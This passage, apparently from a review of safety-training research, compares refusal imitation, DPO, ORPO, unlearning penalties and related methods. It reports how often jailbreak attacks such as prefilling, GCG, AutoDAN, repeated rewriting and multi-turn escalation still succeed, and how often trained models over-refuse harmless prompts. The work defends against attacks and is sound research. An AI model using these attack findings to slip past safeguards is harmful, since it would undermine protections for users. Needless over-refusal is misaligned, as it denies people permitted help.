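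The results on plain requests support the same reading. Refusal imitation cut Mistral's rate on unseen plain requests from 67 to 34 percent and Llama's from 25 to 17 percent, while every method with a penalty lowered the rate to 2 percent or less. But after refusal imitation, Llama still answered 16 percent of the plain requests it had been trained to refuse. One hundred refusals and four passes through the data were evidently too little for refusal imitation, and a developer with thousands of examples might do better. The comparison therefore mainly shows how much each method gets from a small dataset.

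Refusal imitation gave Llama no protection against prefilling. This is expected, because its loss never trains the model on what follows a compliant opening.

Repeated rewriting was the most successful attack on nearly all of the models trained with a penalty. Many of the failures involved diffuse content such as propaganda. Rewriting may also change the kind of answer requested, which would make a penalty on the original kind less effective. Zou and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own tests of Circuit Breaker on Mistral. It cut the average success rate over plain requests and nine kinds of attack from 76.7 to 9.8 percent, but repeated rewriting still succeeded 23.3 percent of the time, more than any other attack.

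Zhang and colleagues argue that harmful answers have to become sufficiently improbable, which they measure by perplexity. The two DPO runs seem to support them. On unseen harmful answers, Llama had a perplexity of 2.2 with the large $\beta$ and about 855,000 with the small one, and the small $\beta$ gave much better protection. However, $\beta$ changes how strongly DPO imitates refusals as well as how strongly it penalizes harmful answers. Perplexity also doesn't track protection closely. With the large $\beta$, the success rate of prefilling on Llama fell from 87 to 12 percent even though perplexity rose only from 1.71 to 2.2. RMU left Llama with a much lower perplexity than Circuit Breaker did, yet fewer hand-written disguises succeeded against it.

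### Why one harmful answer may suppress another

To explain the resistance to disguises, Zhang and colleagues compared Llama's hidden states for plain and disguised requests. The plain harmful requests formed a cluster, which could be why learning to imitate refusals for some of them carried over to others. The disguised versions formed new clusters elsewhere, but harmful answers stayed in one cluster, so a penalty on them should still apply.

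In an unseen answer about hiring a killer, training also reduced the probability of the word "criminal" at one point from 0.51 to 0.00004. Other suppressed phrases had appeared in training. For example, a step about using false identification occurred in a training answer about buying a gun and again in an unseen answer about airport security. Different crimes require some of the same steps, so penalizing one answer directly penalizes parts of others.

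This makes dangerous instructions a better target for penalties than they appeared to be in the pretraining experiments. Their words may be ordinary, but their steps repeat from one topic to the next, and penalizing whole answers can take advantage of that repetition.

Stock openings also became improbable. After one unseen harmful request, the probability of a reply beginning with "Here" fell from 0.23 to about two in a hundred billion. After a question about business etiquette in Japan, it barely changed, falling from 0.934 to 0.928. The model had learned to avoid the opening only after certain requests, so this part of the effect depends on recognizing the request, as refusal imitation does. Avoiding the opening can't explain the prefilling results, where the attacker had already written the opening and the models still didn't continue.

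### Shared content or shared style

The same uncensored model wrote both the harmful training answers and those in the perplexity test, and it often used numbered steps with bold headings. Some of the very large rise in perplexity on unseen answers may therefore be due to their style rather than their harmful content. A good control would have been to check whether perplexity also rose on harmless guides written by the same model.

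Attack success rates are less open to this objection, because the tested model writes its own answers. The objection still has some force for Llama 3.1, since the uncensored model was a version of Llama 3 and probably wrote in a similar style. But Mistral, which comes from a different developer, showed the same pattern, as did three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba. On the Qwen2.5 version with 32 billion parameters, hand-written disguises succeeded 22.9 percent of the time after refusal imitation and 0.2 percent after Safe Unlearning. Style could still matter, because most chatbots lay out instructions in more or less the same way.

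In *Eraser*, penalizing random tokens gave no lasting protection once general ability recovered. Random tokens have neither the content nor the style of a harmful answer, so this experiment also can't separate the effects of penalizing content and penalizing style.

### How new the new requests were

In the main experiment of *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, every model trained on a random half of HarmBench. None trained on theft alone, although the title suggests a model that trained on one crime and lost the ability to assist with another. The test requests were new, but nearly every kind of harm in them probably had a similar request in the training data. For example, if ten of the 200 requests concerned weapons, the chance that none of them would fall in the training half is less than one in a thousand.

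To test a wider range of harms, Zhang and colleagues used AIR-Bench 2024, a set of questions based on regulations and company policies. They took 15 questions from each of 16 risk categories and attacked Llama with GCG after Safe Unlearning. Many of the failures came from categories such as discrimination and hate, where the harm is often implicit. For example, a request to sort people's profiles by nationality can produce a biased result without asking for any forbidden information. Other failures came from categories such as privacy and sexual content, where one policy may allow an answer that another prohibits.

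The failure on hateful language is striking because penalties had worked best there in pretraining. The pretraining penalty covered a huge number of toxic sentences, while the HarmBench training set had only 100 answers of all kinds. A penalty seems to carry over to harms that resemble the penalized examples, not to harm in general. Zhang and colleagues tested only Safe Unlearning on these questions, so it's unknown whether refusal imitation would have done better. The abstract of the conference version mentions a "generalization boundary" to the ripple effect.

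### Effects on harmless answers

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 harmless questions that drew on the same facts as the penalized answers, such as how a city's water supply works or how software that hides a user's location can be used legally. After Safe Unlearning, Llama gave detailed and useful answers to 97 percent of the questions and Mistral to 99 percent. The models had kept the facts and lost only the tendency to combine them into harmful instructions, which is good for users but makes "unlearning" a misleading name.

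The same Llama model refused 29.6 percent of the XSTest prompts, likely because those prompts, unlike the 100 questions, are worded to resemble harmful requests. Mistral trained with Safe Unlearning did much better, refusing 7.2 percent.

Circuit Breaker had the best balance on Llama, refusing only 5.2 percent of the harmless prompts. That figure may slightly understate how often it fails to help with harmless prompts. In the published examples, it often answers harmful requests with strings of meaningless fragments, and a count of refusals would miss any similar answers to harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding prompts like those in XSTest to the retain set, as Zou and colleagues did. This should reduce over-refusal, but XSTest would then no longer measure how the model treats unfamiliar prompts.

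### Which term did the work

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues removed two of Safe Unlearning's three terms, one at a time. Without the retain set, Llama still had its knowledge but could no longer hold a normal conversation. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 6.78 to 3.23, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 67.4 to 66.3. Without refusal imitation, both models produced the gibberish quoted earlier. The appendix gives no attack success rates for these runs.

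Other results fill most of that gap. Refusal imitation with a retain set, which is Safe Unlearning without the penalty, did badly against disguises. RMU and Circuit Breaker, which use a retain set and a penalty but no refusal imitation, did well against most disguises, except for RMU on Mistral. In *Eraser*, removing the term that preserved refusals raised the success rate of the role-play disguise only from 0.6 to 2.9 percent. The penalty seems to provide most of the resistance to disguises, while refusal imitation mainly makes the replies readable. However, both models in the ripple-effect study already had some safety training, so even a "penalty only" run started from a model that could refuse.

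*JPU* (2026) describes existing unlearning defenses as using either gradient ascent on harmful answers or a fixed refusal as the training target. By that description, some "unlearning" methods imitate refusals, so the label alone doesn't show how a method trains the model.

### Later tests of the ripple effect

In *SafeLLM*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared Safe Unlearning with their own method, which locates and edits the parts of a model most responsible for harmful words. They trained three older models on AdvBench and tested them on requests from other collections. Disguised requests from StrongReject succeeded against Llama 2 7B Chat 71.5 percent of the time after refusal imitation, 24.5 percent after DPO, 7.9 percent after SafeLLM and 6.9 percent after Safe Unlearning. Refusal imitation, DPO and SafeLLM ranked in the same order on the other two models.

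This supports the ripple effect with a different research group, different models and different test requests. Li, Wu and colleagues write that SafeLLM had the lowest rate in every comparison, but their own Llama 2 results show a lower rate for Safe Unlearning. The paper also gives one success rate as 5.9 percent in the text and 6.3 percent in a table. The small differences between the unlearning methods therefore deserve little weight, but the gap between all of them and refusal imitation is too large for such errors to explain.

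Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) report a less favorable result in *Exclusive Unlearning*. They trained four small models on medical questions while applying gradient ascent to 40,000 harmful answers, 400 times as many as in the ripple-effect study. The models gave no harmful answers to plain requests from two other collections, but disguised requests succeeded 21 to 42 percent of the time. The worst result was for OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, where one set of disguised requests succeeded 42.1 percent of the time. Medical training without the penalty gave 45.9 percent, so the penalty did almost nothing against those disguises.

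When requests were disguised, DPO did better than gradient ascent on all four models, though only slightly on one of them. Its rates ranged from 2.5 to 28.6 percent. *Eraser*'s rates ranged from under 1 percent on one model to 45 percent on another. The steadiest earlier method, from *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024), had rates between 5.7 and 11.9 percent. It trains a copy of the model to be more harmful and then subtracts the resulting parameter changes from the original.

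Several differences could explain why 40,000 penalized answers gave less protection than 100. Sasaki and colleagues used gradient ascent instead of NPO, smaller models and a retain set limited to medicine. Their gradient ascent run also lacked refusal imitation, but so did Circuit Breaker, which resisted similar disguises. Whatever the reason, penalizing harmful answers does not guarantee protection against disguised requests, and the amount of data does not determine whether it works.

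Their own method does not need carry-over. It makes the model's predictions nearly random on everything except the medical data, and a program replaces the nonsense with a fixed refusal. Disguised requests succeeded at most 0.3 percent of the time. The model loses the ability to talk about anything but medicine, so the method suits a medical assistant but not a general chatbot.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, question whether low attack success rates on new requests reflect erasure. They argue that a penalty often leaves the parameters behind a harmful answer intact and turns other parameters into suppressors. Their method prevents this by updating only the parameters that promoted the harmful text. Before any further training, the restriction made almost no difference: Qwen2.5-3B refused 91 percent of disguised harmful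 requests with it and 90.5 percent without it. After the researchers fine-tuned the model again on some of the harmful data, it refused 88.6 percent with the restriction and 81.2 percent without it. Two models can therefore do about equally well on unseen requests even if the protection is much more fragile in one of them.

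## Preference optimization and imitation compared on similar safety data

The ripple-effect study used only 100 examples for refusal imitation, so the method's weakness against disguised requests could be due to a lack of data. Other experiments have used hundreds or thousands of examples and compared imitation with ORPO or DPO on similar requests. Preference training did much better in some of them, but in others it made little or no difference.

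### ORPO and imitation on three models

Nguyen and colleagues trained three copies of each of three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They trained the first copy to imitate safe responses and the second to imitate responses that began with written reasoning about whether the request was harmful. They trained the third on pairs of safe and harmful answers using ORPO, which combines imitation of the safe answers with a mild penalty on the harmful ones.

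The models were tested on 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a collection based on jailbreaks found in real use, and on 420 StrongREJECT prompts, most of them disguised in standard ways, such as role-play. The last column of the table gives the share of 250 harmless XSTest prompts that each model refused. All figures are percentages, in the order Llama, Gemma, Qwen.

| Training | WildJailbreak attack success | StrongREJECT attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
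|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 / 59.1 / 51.2 | 65.5 / 72.1 / 33.3 | 6.0 / 0.4 / 17.2 |
| Imitation | 47.8 / 44.2 / 35.3 | 34.3 / 31.0 / 7.4 | 59.6 / 36.0 / 62.4 |
| Imitation with reasoning | 45.3 / 38.6 / 36.6 | 6.7 / 7.9 / 4.3 | 42.8 / 0.8 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 21.8 / 3.4 / 18.8 | 1.2 / 0.0 / 3.8 | 34.4 / 31.6 / 32.0 |

ORPO did better than plain imitation on every measure for all three models, although the difference in over-refusal on Gemma is small enough to be due to chance. The imitation models answered more harmful requests even though they also refused more harmless ones, so ORPO's advantage can't come from a general tendency to refuse more.

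Reasoning helped a lot on StrongREJECT but hardly at all on WildJailbreak, so better imitation can handle standard disguises without generalizing to more varied ones. In an appendix table, reasoning reduces attack success the most, which contradicts the paper's main results.

The training data differed between methods, although Nguyen and colleagues describe it as the same. The imitation runs used 16,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a general collection, and 4,000 safety prompts from BeaverTails. ORPO needs a rejected answer for each preferred one, so for that run the team assembled 11,179 examples from the full BeaverTails collection. ORPO therefore had nearly three times as many safety examples, apparently with no harmless instructions from Alpaca mixed in.

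The comparison lacks a control model trained only to imitate the preferred answers from ORPO's pairs. Nguyen and colleagues set the weight of ORPO's penalty to 0.1, so ORPO is mostly imitation. Much of ORPO's advantage could come from the additional safe answers, and these results can't separate their effect from that of the penalty.

ORPO may also have done more damage to general ability. On 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing would score 25 percent, the Llama model scored 35.5 percent after imitation and 28.5 percent after ORPO. Gemma scored about 53 percent after imitation and 45 percent after ORPO. On Qwen, the gap was 1.5 points in one pair of runs and 9.5 in another. ORPO's data lacked ordinary instructions, which could explain the difference. A damaged model can also look safe, because LlamaGuard-3, the classifier that judged the answers,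 checks for harmful content and would count an incoherent answer as a failed attack.

Nguyen and colleagues cite two earlier studies less favorable to ORPO. By their account, Janiak and colleagues (2026) found that ORPO generalized worst on safety, and Thakkar and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with it resisted persona shifts but generalized less well. Nguyen and colleagues give no figures from either study and do not discuss the conflict with their own results. The conflict is a good reason not to treat ORPO's lead here as a general property of the method, particularly since it comes from one training run per model.

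### Changes inside the three models

Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching to find the parts of each model that produce refusals. They tested attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. They ran a model on a harmful prompt, replaced one component's output with its output on a harmless prompt, and measured how far the model moved from refusing toward complying. A score of 1 means the replacement moved it all the way. A negative score means the component had been suppressing refusal.

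In Llama, the component with the largest effect after plain imitation was an attention head that worked against refusal, with a score of −0.33. The same head scored −0.20 after training with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO, which spread refusal over several MLP blocks. In Gemma, both plain imitation and ORPO spread refusal evenly over many components. In Qwen, MLP blocks dominated after all three kinds of training. ORPO therefore did not produce the same circuit in every model.

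The refusal direction is the average difference between a model's internal states on harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, the directions after imitation and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after training with reasoning. Adding a small penalty changed the models' behavior considerably but seems to have changed the mechanism less than adding reasoning did. That would make sense if ORPO worked here mainly as a more effective form of imitation.

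Nguyen and colleagues want three properties from safety training. Refusal should not depend on a few components, making a model safer should not make it less capable, and a developer should be able to correct the model's safety behavior with small edits. They conclude that none of the three methods provides all three properties, and they call this an alignment trilemma.

The evidence for the trilemma comes largely from steering, which adds a multiple of the refusal direction to a model's internal state while it writes. On Llama, moderately strong steering toward refusal cut the MMLU score to between 0 and 4 percent whichever method had trained the model, so the cause is Llama more than the training objective. On Gemma, steering the ORPO model away from refusal reduced over-refusal from 31.6 to 20.4 percent, while attack success rose only from 3.2 to 4.0 percent and the MMLU score held steady.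 This seems to have corrected the over-refusal fairly well. The paper still counts over-refusal against ORPO, although plain imitation caused more of it on every model.

The measurements are also somewhat unstable. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma ORPO model twice under matched conditions, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. The trilemma is best read as describing three methods on three models of one size, not as proof that a developer must always give up one of the properties.

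### Training a model to refuse after a harmful start

Zhao and colleagues object that DPO's shared weight, $\sigma(-\Delta)$, can become very small before the refusal has become likely. Suppose the refusal still has its original probability of 0.4, but training has lowered the log-probability of the harmful answer by 20, and the probability it lost has gone to other responses. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value they used, $\Delta$ is 10 and the weight is about 0.00005. DPO has almost stopped training the model to refuse, even though it refuses less than half the time. Ordinary imitation would still raise the refusal's logit by 0.6 times the step size.

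They also argue that if shared features happen to make a response outside the training data more likely, DPO's loss does not push its probability back down, whereas imitation would.

Zhao and colleagues therefore give the refusal and the penalty separate terms in a loss they call DOOR, for dual-objective optimization for refusal:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = -\log P(y_s \mid x, y_{h,<k}) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{P(y_h \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}\right)$$

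The first term is refusal imitation with one change, called augmentation. The model sees the request followed by a random number of words from the start of a harmful answer, and learns to break off and refuse. Ordinary refusal imitation does not train the model at these later positions in the answer. The second term is NPO.

Without the augmentation, a training step moves the logits along

$$g_s - W g_h$$

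where $W$ is the NPO weight. The logit of any other response $i$ changes by $-(1-W)p_i$. At the first step $W$ is 1, so other responses do not move. As the harmful answer becomes rare, $W$ falls toward zero and the loss behaves more and more like plain imitation. The paper's own version of this gradient omits a factor of two, which makes it look as if the loss lowers other responses from the beginning.

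Zhao and colleagues collected 400 harmful requests. The original model generated the refusals, a copy fine-tuned to be harmful generated the answers to penalize, and 400 ordinary instructions served as the retain set. The table gives attack success rates in percent for Llama-3-8B and then Gemma-2-2B. AutoDAN is an automated search like GCG, but it produces readable text. The multi-turn attack begins with harmless questions and works up to the harmful request.

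| Method | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 / 34.6 | 30.7 / 19.0 | 19.8 / 9.8 | 52.1 / 55.4 |
| Augmented imitation | 7.1 / 1.0 | 14.3 / 15.6 | 13.6 / 2.0 | 51.1 / 50.5 |
| DPO | 21.0 / 6.0 | 13.3 / 14.8 | 13.8 / 4.8 | 52.1 / 44.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 / 0.9 | 9.3 / 10.6 | 9.5 / 1.5 | 48.9 / 52.5 |
| Weighted DOOR | 3.4 / 0.5 | 9.3 / 10.3 | 8.8 / 2.0 | 44.7 / 34.7 |

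The most important result here is the 7.1 percent for imitation under prefilling. In the ripple-effect study, imitation gave another Llama model no protection against this attack. Placing the refusals after harmful openings removed most of the weakness without penalizing harmful completions, so the earlier failure had more to do with where in a response the model learned to refuse than with imitation itself.

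Adding the NPO penalty to augmented imitation modestly improved robustness to GCG and AutoDAN further. On Llama, GCG succeeded 14.3 percent of the time without the penalty and 9.3 percent with it. The attacks used HarmBench requests that were not in the training data, so this is some evidence that a penalty helps on new requests. Zhao and colleagues developed the attacks against the original models and reused them on the trained ones, which makes them weaker than attacks developed against each trained model would be.

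In a separate comparison, augmentation improved every method, but it helped DPO less than imitation. Prefilling attacks succeeded about as often against NPO as against DPO. Without augmentation, models tended to become more vulnerable as the attacker supplied more of the answer. The probabilities support the argument about gradients, since after a harmful opening the DPO-trained model gave the refusal's words a lower probability than the original model did. DPO and NPO also changed the models' predictions mainly at the first few tokens, whereas augmented imitation changed them further into the answer.

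Weighted DOOR puts more weight on the words that matter most in a refusal, such as "cannot". Zhao and colleagues identified these words by comparing the probabilities in a DPO-trained model with those in the original. The weighting helped most against multi-turn attacks, where the other versions had little effect. On Llama, these attacks succeeded about equally often after the other three methods, in 48 of 94 conversations after augmented imitation, 49 after DPO and 46 after unweighted DOOR.

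Zhao and colleagues conclude that how often prefilling attacks succeed is a reliable guide to a model's general robustness. The published Circuit Breaker model, which they also tested, is an exception. Prefilling succeeded against it 33.8 percent of the time, far more often than against DOOR, but GCG succeeded only 4.5 percent of the time and multi-turn attacks 21.3 percent. The model's training data resembled HarmBench, which may partly explain these results.

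The over-refusal figures are hard to use. Every model in the table, including the originals, refused about 40 to 46 percent of what the paper describes as 350 harmless XSTest prompts. Nguyen and colleagues count only 250 harmless prompts in that set, so some of the refused prompts were probably harmful.

### Three DPO attempts on a Portuguese model

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) report in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* that DPO failed in three attempts to make a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters refuse harmful requests.

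In the most informative attempt, on the first generation of the model, each pair contrasted a good refusal with the harmful answer the model itself had given. After 153 steps, the model ranked nearly all the training pairs correctly, with an average margin ($\Delta$ in the DPO loss) of 1.03, but it refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. Menezes and colleagues conclude that the margin compares two fixed texts and does little to predict the first word the model will write when it answers freely.

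Their training figures also show that the penalty was weak. The implied reward, which is $\beta$ (0.1 here) times the change in log-probability, rose by 0.85 for refusals and fell by only 0.18 for harmful answers. The log-probability of a whole harmful answer therefore fell by about 1.8, so if the answer had 100 tokens, each token's probability fell by roughly 2 percent. In the ripple-effect study, DPO with a small $\beta$ cut the probability of each token in such answers by an average factor of nearly 800,000.

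The refusals gained more, becoming about 5,000 times as likely. But a particular refusal that starts at a probability of one in a trillion would still almost never appear. DPO can satisfy its objective without making that refusal common because the objective rewards relative changes in probability.

The learning rate was a tenth of what both Nguyen and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used, which probably explains much of the difference. The other two attempts used pairs from other sources. One of them, on the second generation of the model, drew on a collection of about 28,400 pairs and was no more successful, so a shortage of pairs can't be the whole explanation.

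Imitation then succeeded on the second-generation model. Menezes and colleagues trained it on 1,539 refusals, 280 examples of helping with legitimate requests and 1,700 general instructions. It refused 97.2 percent of 218 held-out harmful requests, up from about 1 to 3 percent before this training. An automatic check did not count the other six responses as refusals, but the researchers read them and found only one real failure. This is strong evidence that refusal imitation can carry over to new requests, although it does not test resistance to an attacker. It is weaker evidence against DPO, because Menezes and colleagues never tried DPO with a much stronger penalty.

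### How much harmless data imitation needs

A model that imitates only refusals soon learns to refuse most harmless prompts too. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, tested this on five models that can write Arabic. Three refused more than 80 percent of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two did within 30.

Mixing in harmless examples restored much of the models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. With its best mixture, each model refused about 90 to 93 percent of harmful prompts and 14 to 23 percent of harmless ones. For four of the five models, that mixture contained only 5 percent refusals. Fanar, a model built for Arabic, needed 20 percent, because with 5 percent it refused only about 80 percent of the harmful prompts.

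Menezes and colleagues ran a more controlled test, keeping the refusals and the helpful examples fixed and varying only the share of general instructions. As that share rose from 10 to 50 percent, over-refusal dropped from 32.4 to 5.9 percent. Refusals of harmful requests stayed at 100 percent until general instructions made up 30 percent of the data, then fell to between 87.5 and 93.8 percent. The exact best share is uncertain because the test used only 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts.

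The kind of harmless training example matters as well as the number. An earlier version of the Portuguese model refused to help people who asked how to support a friend in crisis. Adding examples of such requests, with the share of general data almost unchanged, cut over-refusal from 23.5 to 11.8 percent. This may explain why imitation did so badly on harmless prompts in the comparison with ORPO. Four fifths of its training data was harmless, but ordinary Alpaca instructions seldom look like harmful requests, so a model can learn to answer them and still refuse anything that contains an alarming word.

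ORPO over-refused less without any Alpaca data. This may be because many of the preferred answers in its pairs were cautious but useful replies instead of refusals, so the model could learn from the pairs how to respond to sensitive topics.

### Pairs that also penalize refusals

To reduce over-refusal, a developer can include pairs in which the request is harmless, the preferred response is helpful and the rejected response is a refusal. DPO then penalizes refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful answers to harmful ones. Whether the model becomes safer depends on how well it distinguishes the two kinds of request.

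After imitation training, Zbib and colleagues trained their models on such a mixture, with 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless pairs. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused before and after DPO. They had no directly comparable result for Fanar.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6 → 13.7 | 92.4 → 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6 → 17.9 | 92.8 → 86.1 |
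| ALLaM-7B | 16.5 → 16.3 | 92.3 → 88.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.0 → 31.3 | 92.8 → 96.2 |

After DPO, three of the four models refused fewer prompts of every kind, while Llama refused more. DPO did not improve both measures on any of the four models, and on ALLaM it made one worse and barely improved the other. These figures count only refusals, and a response that isn't a refusal may still be safe. In a sample that people checked, 25 of the 44 non-refusals to harmful prompts were harmful. The rest were confused, partly refused or safely redirected the user.

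The recipe was also fragile. With a different set of harmless pairs, two Llama training runs meant to differ only in the order of the examples produced models that refused 29.5 and 74.8 percent of harmless prompts. Zbib and colleagues point out that the training software reshuffled the examples, so the difference can't be attributed to their order.

In the 2026 version of *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3, a family of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Each model wrote its own safety guideline from a few examples, then learned to imitate 400 responses it had produced when given the guideline. The researchers then applied DPO to pairs built from the mistakes the model still made, 120 for harmful prompts and 120 for harmless ones. The mistake on a harmless prompt was a refusal, so here too the training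 penalized refusals as well as harmful answers.

Nearly all of the improvement came from imitation. The 8-billion-parameter model responded safely to 48.6 percent of disguised WildJailbreak requests before imitation, 90.0 percent after imitation, and 87.6 percent after DPO. The 14-billion-parameter model responded safely to 94.3 percent after each. DPO reduced over-refusal on harmless WildJailbreak prompts by one percentage point in each model.

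The differences were larger when an automated attacker adapted its prompts to each model. Both attacks used a genetic search, one over jailbreak templates and the other over text added to the end of the request. Success rates, in percent, were as follows:

| Model | Attack | No safety training added | Imitation | Imitation, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Template | 76 | 51 | 46 |
| Qwen3-8B | Added text | 84 | 58 | 65 |
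| Qwen3-14B | Template | 54 | 28 | 51 |
| Qwen3-14B | Added text | 82 | 57.6 | 64 |

Adding DPO made three of the four results worse, and it removed nearly all the protection that imitation had provided against the template attack on the larger model. Each rate comes from 100 requests, so the 7-point differences could be noise, but the change from 28 to 51 almost certainly is not. Wang and colleagues do not explain this change. Penalizing refusals on harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks may also have reduced refusals on real jailbreaks of the same style.

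At first glance, the Hausa results favor DPO. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 safe responses to harmful prompts in Hausa, a West African language. The model then refused 40.5 percent of harmless prompts. After DPO, it refused 11 percent of them and still refused all 500 harmful prompts.

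However, the untuned model had refused 9.6 percent of the harmless prompts and all of the harmful ones. A judge model rated 96 percent of its replies to the harmful prompts as low-quality Hausa, so it seemed safe mostly because it could barely write the language. Imitation raised the quality score for these replies from 0.02 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, and DPO lowered it back to 0.02. Helpfulness also returned to almost exactly its original level. DPO appears to have undone both the good and bad effects of imitation, with little sign that it taught the model to judge requests better.

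Lemofouet and colleagues also trained on 7,000 additional machine-translated examples that nobody had corrected. These cut imitation's false refusals considerably, to 24.5 percent, but did not change DPO's. Both responses in each additional pair were safe and differed only in quality. Penalizing the worse of two safe responses does not teach a model anything about harmful ones, so some of DPO's apparent weakness comes from the pairs it was trained on.

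### The model before preference training

The Portuguese model almost never refused before its safety training, so squeezing would have favored other compliant answers. The models in the ripple-effect study and the DOOR experiments had already learned to refuse many requests. ORPO's success on base models fits this pattern because its full imitation term keeps training the refusal directly. A penalty probably works best on a model that already refuses or in a loss that also includes a full imitation term for refusals.

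A model's refusal rate may not be enough to predict how it will respond to DPO. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an OLMo-2-1B partly trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on 500 million more tokens from a single source, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. After the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusals, all six copies scored within about one point of each other on refusal, ability and instruction following.

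The same DPO run, which used general helpfulness pairs and had no safety aim, made all the copies refuse fewer harmful requests. Refusal rates fell by an average of 32.2 percentage points for the copy trained last on web pages and 24.0 points for the copy trained last on safety text. Essays and policy documents about how AI should behave gave no consistent protection, although they contained more explicit refusals than the safety text did.

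The order of the training text also mattered. Lu and colleagues gave two further copies the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. On AdvBench, the copy that read the safety text last lost 2.6 points, and the copy that read it first lost 12.7. Ending on safety text also helped when they replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems, and when they repeated the DPO experiment on another small model, Pythia-1B.

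The effect shrank as the final 500 million tokens became a smaller share of training. It was about 9 points when they equaled 1 percent of earlier training, 3 points at 0.1 percent, and close to zero for a model that had already seen 4 trillion tokens. The safety copy also refused more harmless prompts, and the copies differed at most weakly in how much harmful text they produced, as measured by a classifier. Lu and colleagues therefore show that late pretraining can make refusals more durable, but this does not necessarily make a model safer.

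Their result makes comparisons across different models harder to interpret. DPO's opposite effect on Llama in the Arabic experiments, for example, could come from something in Llama's earlier training that refusal rates did not reveal. To isolate the effect of a penalty, researchers would need to start every method from the same checkpoint, give each the same preferred responses and harmless examples, and vary only the strength of the penalty. The DOOR experiments come closest to this, and in them the penalty improved modestly on imitation that was already well designed.

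## Tests in other languages and other forms of request

Other languages are a good test of whether a penalty generalizes beyond the wording it was trained on, because translation changes nearly every token of both the request and the answer.

### Penalizing toxic English text

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train six multilingual models on 24,576 English pairs. Each pair contained a preferred non-toxic continuation and a rejected toxic continuation of the same prompt, a Wikipedia passage. The models had to continue text rather than respond to a user, so the training involved no refusals.

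The test used about 1,000 prompts meant to elicit toxic text in each of 17 languages, including English. The model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt. Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated each continuation from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.5 counted as toxic. The table gives averages over the 17 languages before and after training. A separate model measured perplexity, and diversity is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct.

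| Model | Chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.7 → 23.7 | 0.83 → 0.81 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% → 6.3% | 18.6 → 25.4 | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.1 → 21.6 | 0.81 → 0.81 |
| Llama2 7B | 55.5% → 21.4% | 14.3 → 17.0 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Llama3 8B | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.3 → 19.9 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% → 23.2% | 15.8 → 18.3 | 0.78 → 0.66 |

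The text became less fluent, with perplexity rising by 13 to 37 percent. Some of this is probably unavoidable, because about 40 percent of the prompts contain toxic words and a polite continuation is often unnatural. For example, after a hateful threat in English, the trained mGPT continued with a bland quotation about people coming together. A higher learning rate reduced toxicity further but also raised perplexity. Diversity fell noticeably only in the Llama and Aya models.

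The four larger models improved less than the two small ones, and Li and colleagues think this is because they were trained differently. The researchers updated every parameter of the small models, but for the larger ones they trained only adapters, small sets of added parameters that made up less than 2 percent of the total. When they trained BLOOM 1.7B both ways for the same number of steps, the adapter version stayed more toxic. This supports their explanation, although size could also have some effect.

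In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, which, along with Arabic, had the least text in the model's pretraining data. The 17 languages tested are all fairly well represented online, because Perspective API covers only such languages, so the study can't show what happens in languages with very little text.

### Neurons that respond to several languages

To explain why English training worked elsewhere, Li and colleagues looked inside mGPT's MLP blocks. The output of one block can be written as a sum over its neurons:

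$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \phi(k_j \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The key vector $k_j$ determines which inputs activate neuron $j$, and $a_j$ is the strength of that activation. The neuron adds the value vector $v_j$ to the hidden state, which makes some tokens more likely. Earlier work had found neurons that promote toxic words in English-only models.

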